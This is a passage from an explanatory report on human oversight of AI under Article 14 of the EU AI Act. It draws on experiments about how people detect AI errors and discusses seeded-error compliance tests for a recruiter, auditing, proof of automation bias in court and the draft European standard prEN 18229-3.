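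Showing overseers where information comes from can help them catch errors. In the CV experiment, some participants saw coloured lines linking each entry to its place in the CV, along with the system's estimated certainty. They found 93.2% of the errors, compared with 88.1% for the others. However, the system showed low certainty only for wrong entries, a hint that a real tool might not provide. Showing a few entries at a time made no significant difference overall, but it seemed to help when errors were rare, with participants finding 90.6% of them instead of 84.4%.

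*Humans Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (Braun, Greve and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by most of the same team, reports two experiments. Error detection depended on both what people learned before the task and how the system presented information during it.

A recommendation can change how much evidence people require without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. Some received no help, some received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation required less evidence to say the theme was present. Their criterion, which measures this threshold, was 0.19 lower than that of people without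 help, and adding an explanation increased the gap to 0.34. The criterion of people who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from that of people without help.

Benk and Miller warn that this matters for oversight, since two interfaces with equal accuracy can lead people to make different kinds of mistakes. The warning is reasonable, but the "signal" in their experiment was the presence of a theme, not an error by the AI. A lower criterion therefore meant that people were more willing to report a theme, which does not show that they were more willing to object to the system.

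Telling overseers that an output came from AI may also affect whether they catch its errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, along with a list of which of its five answers were correct. The exercise deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked them to set their own grade.

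When the proposed grade was too low, teachers corrected it less fully if they thought it came from AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the remaining error was 22% larger, although the simple averages, 1.39 and 1.59 points, differ by only about 14%. When the proposed grade was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference. The first result is worrying for recruitment, because an unjustified rejection resembles a grade that is too low. But every proposed grade was wrong and each teacher corrected only one, so the experiment cannot separate sensitivity from the criterion.

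**The person.** In *Bias in the loop*, an annotation experiment with 2,784 people, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that people sceptical of AI were better at detecting its errors. They were also more accurate, which suggests that they were not objecting indiscriminately. Among the Greek teachers, those who deferred most to the AI were younger, highly educated and confident with technology. Employers might easily choose such people to oversee a new tool.

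Knowledge of a task may improve sensitivity without changing the criterion. In the word experiment, people who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge did not predict how much evidence they needed. The participants were laypeople, so this is weak evidence about recruiters with years of experience.

Differences between groups of people also need careful interpretation. Men had slightly higher sensitivity than women in all five pay studies, even when the task did not mention discrimination. Jakob and colleagues suspect that this difference reflects which men and women signed up for and finished the studies, so it would be a poor reason to prefer male recruiters.

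### Noticing a failing system and acting on errors

People can correct some individual errors without noticing that the system has started to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in stages to 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

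The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten recordings to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% was also their hit rate, the share of errors they caught. That block had no correct recommendations, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated for it. Afterwards, only 12.5% of the physicians reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

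Half of the physicians had to classify each recording themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. The researchers expected this to make them more independent, but in the last block they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. Their initial classifications did not become less accurate as the system deteriorated, but the physicians became less confident in them. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have doubted their own judgement more than they doubted the AI. The study was small and the system's decline was unusually steep, so the result does not show that forming an independent view first is generally harmful.

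It does show why a hit rate needs a comparison. In the first block, the physicians with AI were 81% accurate, while the AI alone was 90% accurate. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians had done before seeing its recommendations. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight could count as successful if people and AI together either outperform the AI alone or do no worse than people alone. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding goal, which they call synergy, where people and AI together outperform either alone.

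An overseer may also detect an error and not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some errors that the researchers had planted. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. Recruiter A has the same false-alarm rate but catches almost twice the share of errors. The experts also caught a smaller share of false negatives (40%) than of false positives (51%). If the same holds in recruitment, a qualification that the tool left out may be harder to notice than one it invented.

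The experts could also revise their own ratings of the videos, and they changed 21% of them where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Their revisions therefore barely reflected the errors they had noticed. This isn't necessarily a failure to intervene, because keeping one's own rating can be the right response to a faulty output. But researchers have to record what people notice separately from what they change. An employer with only a log of overrides could not tell whether a recruiter who confirmed a faulty rejection had missed the fault, or had seen it and decided that the override report was too much trouble.

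## Turning the criteria into a compliance test

Someone who has to approve the recruiter's oversight can use a checklist to inspect the arrangements or run an experiment to test whether they work. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between the two. Their short position paper compares the approaches by argument, without trying either.

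### Checklists and experiments

A checklist would turn Article 14 into items for an internal or external auditor to tick. Langer and colleagues give three examples, which amount to the following:

- Someone has made the oversight person aware that they tend to trust AI outputs too much.
- The oversight person has had adequate training to understand what the system can and cannot do.
- A stop button lets the oversight person intervene in the system's operation.

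An auditor could easily check these by reading the recruiter's training records and pressing the button. But the items restate Article 14 and are just as vague. The second depends on what counts as "adequate", which is what the auditor needed to know. One could also keep adding items indefinitely, such as another skill the recruiter should have or a maximum length for their shifts. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check. The main danger is that a recruiter who catches none of the system's errors could pass on every item.

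In an experiment, people would oversee the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they detected faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode only the outputs they should have. Researchers could also compare designs, such as two kinds of explanation. Experiments produce evidence of effectiveness, but running them requires training in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not transfer, for example from recruiters at a hospital to recruiters at a supermarket chain who use the same tool. A software update or a change of staff might also require a new test.

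Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but an unclear result seems a poor reason to test. The employer who most needs an experiment may pass every item on the checklist and have a recruiter who has confirmed 900 recommendations in a row. Very fast decisions or an unusually low override rate would probably be better reasons.

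They also warn that without concrete, testable standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". The problem is worst when an audit relies on justifications made after the fact. Suppose an authority asks the employer why one recruiter reviewed 400 applications a day. The employer could reply that experienced recruiters work quickly and that this was the best arrangement available. The authority would struggle to refute this if nobody had set a maximum caseload or a minimum hit rate beforehand. Uncertainty can also hurt companies that want to comply. Small ones without a compliance department, in particular, may decide not to use AI at all.

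### A seeded-error test for the recruiter

In a seeded-error test, the tester takes past applications that independent reviewers have assessed, plants faults in some of the tool's recommendations and mixes them with sound ones. The faults might include a misread date, a missing qualification and an unrecognised foreign diploma. Before the recruiter starts, the tester writes down the right answer for each case, the lowest acceptable hit rate and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The recruiter then works at their usual pace on their usual screen, and records any fault they notice separately from their final decision.

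AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, recommends something similar in a non-binding guide to human oversight. The provider would build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, to test whether people trust the system too much. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The guide's section on forced errors doesn't specify how many errors to plant or how many a person must catch.

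Suppose the pass mark is a hit rate of 70%, and the recruiter catches 40 of 50 seeded errors. Their score of 80% is above the mark, but they might have scored higher or lower on a different 50. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true hit rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

| Seeded errors caught | Observed hit rate | 95% interval | Lower end above 70%? |
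|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% | No |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% | Yes |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% | No |
| 42 of 50 | 84% | 71% to 92% | Yes |
| 120 of 150 | 80% | 73% to 86% | Yes |

Catching 8 of 10 errors, or 40 of 50, doesn't prove whether the recruiter meets the 70% mark. If the employer insists on proof that they do, good recruiters will often fail. With 50 errors, someone with a true hit rate of 80% would catch the 42 or more needed to pass only about three times in ten. With 150 errors, they would pass roughly three times in four.

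The employer could instead pass anyone who catches 70% of the errors in the test. But if the test contains only ten errors, someone who catches half of all errors on average would pass about one time in six. Whoever sets the rule has to decide whether applicants or recruiters should bear the risk of an unlucky result.

A pass mark for hits also needs a limit on false alarms, because a recruiter who objects to everything will catch every error. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, and this omission may encourage providers to design systems that people override too readily. A test that counted only hits would add to that incentive.

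### Why planting more errors can flatter the recruiter

If 5% of the tool's recommendations are normally wrong, a realistic test with 50 errors needs 1,000 applications. At four minutes each, these would take the recruiter about 67 hours. A test with 150 errors would take 200 hours. Making half of the recommendations wrong would fit 50 errors into less than seven hours, but the test would be less realistic.

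However, people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. If recruiter A scored 80% in a test full of errors but in ordinary work was as reluctant to object as recruiter B, A's hit rate would fall to about 51%, with no change in sensitivity. The real shift could be smaller or larger, but a high score on a batch full of errors is weak evidence of how well a recruiter catches errors in a normal week.

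Planting a few errors in the recruiter's everyday work would be more realistic, since recruiters in a test environment may realise they are being tested and pay closer attention than usual. But someone would have to stop every planted rejection before the letter went out, and AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments because they could cause real errors in live use.

Pooling results can hide weak reviewers. If five recruiters each review ten seeded errors, a total of 40 caught out of 50 could mean that four recruiters caught all ten and the fifth caught none.

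Testing whether the recruiter notices patterns is even harder. To find out whether the recruiter notices that the tool marks down women who took parental leave, the tester has to plant that pattern across a batch of applications. Even a batch of 1,000 gives only one result, because the recruiter either notices the pattern or doesn't. The tester would need ten batches to get an interval as narrow as the one for 8 of 10.

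### Who could run the test

The company has to show compliance before it sells the tool, but it rarely controls the staff of the employers who buy it. It could recruit and test its own participants. This would provide evidence that people can oversee the tool, as Article 14(1) requires, but only for people like the participants and under conditions the company chose. The company would also choose the faults and could pick obvious ones.

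Under AESIA's approach, the provider supplies the forced-error function, and the deployer uses it to test its own people before launch and to train them. This seems the most practical arrangement, since the deployer controls the recruiter's caseload and can change it if the results are poor. But the deployer would be judging its own oversight, and a poor result would cost it money.

An outside auditor would be more independent, though not completely. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, warns that auditors may favour the companies they audit to win repeat work. Rotating auditors would reduce this risk, but could leave them with less experience of the systems they examine. Laux also thought that reading a duty to test oversight empirically into the Commission's original proposal would go too far. The final text of Article 14 doesn't mention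 such testing either.

### What an auditor can check for each criterion

Causal power is the easiest criterion to inspect. An auditor can override a test rejection and see whether the applicant appears on the hiring manager's shortlist. They can compare how long an override takes with how soon the rejection letter goes out. They can also look up what happened to earlier overrides, since a manager who reverses most of them has taken away much of the recruiter's power, even if the job description grants it.

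For epistemic access, an auditor can check whether the recruiter sees the original CV, an explanation of the score and a list of the tool's known weaknesses. Checking whether the recruiter understands them requires a separate test. A quiz can cover general knowledge, such as what a score of 40 means, but the auditor needs test cases to see whether the recruiter applies that knowledge to a particular applicant.

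Ordinary work provides little direct evidence of self-control. Laux notes that overseers may lack the time to form their own judgement, or may become tired and bored. An auditor can examine proxies such as caseload, breaks and time spent on each application. An experiment could compare the recruiter's hit rate at the start and end of a full working day, but a one-hour test would probably miss the effects of fatigue and boredom.

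An auditor can assess fitting intentions only through proxies. A racist reviewer who knows about the test can behave well until it is over, so even a good experiment may not expose them. An auditor can check whether the recruiter's bonus depends on speed, whether overrides require extra paperwork and whether the recruiter's overrides fall mainly on one group of applicants, but none of these proves what the recruiter wants. Laux suggests having several people decide together, as juries do, to rely less on any one person's motives. An auditor can easily verify that a second person reviews rejections, although two recruiters with the same bonus scheme may have the same bad incentive.

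Competence can be checked partly through records of qualifications, experience and training. AESIA recommends evaluating people after training to make sure they have absorbed it. The competence needed also depends on the role. In Laux's example of a medical AI system, a doctor who uses it needs to know medicine, while an auditor may instead need advanced statistics to find biased recommendations. Similarly, the recruiter needs to understand CVs and discrimination law, but the person who looks for patterns across thousands of rejections needs other skills.

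Measuring detection performance requires cases with known answers. Besides planting errors, an auditor could ask independent reviewers to reassess a random sample of the recruiter's real cases. This avoids the artificial conditions of a test, but if 5% of recommendations are wrong, a sample of 200 would contain only about ten errors. Reassessment also works only where the reviewers can agree on the right answer. Laux accepts that avoiding deaths and injuries is an uncontroversial benchmark for safety, but warns that there is no such agreement on how well overseers should protect fundamental rights.

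### Proving automation bias in court

The duty to enable awareness of automation bias is especially difficult to enforce. Courts can in principle establish awareness, as they do with other states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases. It is harder to determine what the company has to achieve. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the reading that the company only has to give notice, for example by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that this requirement would mean little if nobody assessed whether the warning worked. On their view, evidence that recruiters over-relied on the tool could help show that the company had breached its duty.

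Finding that evidence is hard because a single decision rarely proves bias. A recruiter who confirms one unfair rejection may have trusted the tool too much, misunderstood the law or misread the CV. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much and take too long. A standardised test might be cheaper, but it is unclear whether one will become available or whether courts would give it weight. Psychologists still disagree about how well the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour.

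Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only viable method for now. A psychologist could examine what the company told recruiters about automation bias and the timestamps on their decisions. If a recruiter spent four seconds on each of 900 applications, the expert could reasonably infer that the recruiter hadn't read the CVs. Even then, the court would not know whether any of the recommendations were wrong.

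In hiring, the parties may disagree about what "wrong" means. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test, but the employer may still consider it fair. Selecting one more woman would remove the difference. A court would have to decide whether the selection was unfair before it could blame a recruiter for accepting it.

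The Act also places the awareness duty on the company, although the employer controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26(2) plausibly gives employers a matching duty, but it doesn't mention automation bias. They want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it everywhere because of the cost.

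### The draft European standard

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI, the British standards body. In the recruitment example, that means the company. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft and publishes its table of contents for free. The table below matches the criteria to the draft's closest headings, based on the headings alone.

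| Criterion | Closest headings in prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Reaction timeframe; disregard; override; reverse; safe state transition |
| Epistemic access | Output interpretation support; training material |
| Self-control | Overload and conflict; awareness of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | None |
| Competence | Manual reviewer competency requirements, for remote biometric identification only |
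| Detection performance | Testing for automation bias |

Causal power has the most headings and is the easiest criterion to inspect. The heading on testing for automation bias is the most relevant to the recruiter's seeded-error test, and its clause takes up less than a page. The heading doesn't specify who does the testing, whether people take part or whether there is a pass mark. The draft may still cover subjects that have no heading, since a clause on overload or training could also deal with incentives or competence. The draft has a separate clause on measures that deployers carry out, which may matter for caseload and staffing.

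The German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026, and no result appears to have been published by early December. BSI's consultation page showed four comments in August. After an enquiry, the responsible committee meets to resolve the comments and must circulate its decisions within two months of that meeting, according to CEN guidance. The draft can then go to a formal vote, skip the vote or go through a second enquiry, so the headings may still change.

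An international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, covers the same subject. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the enquiry period. Following the draft would not give the company a presumption of conformity unless a European version became a harmonised standard and the Commission cited it.

Outsiders may find it hard to follow how the European committee settles these questions. The European Ombudsman called for more transparency, but the inquiry ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record for the reply by the European Commission (2026).
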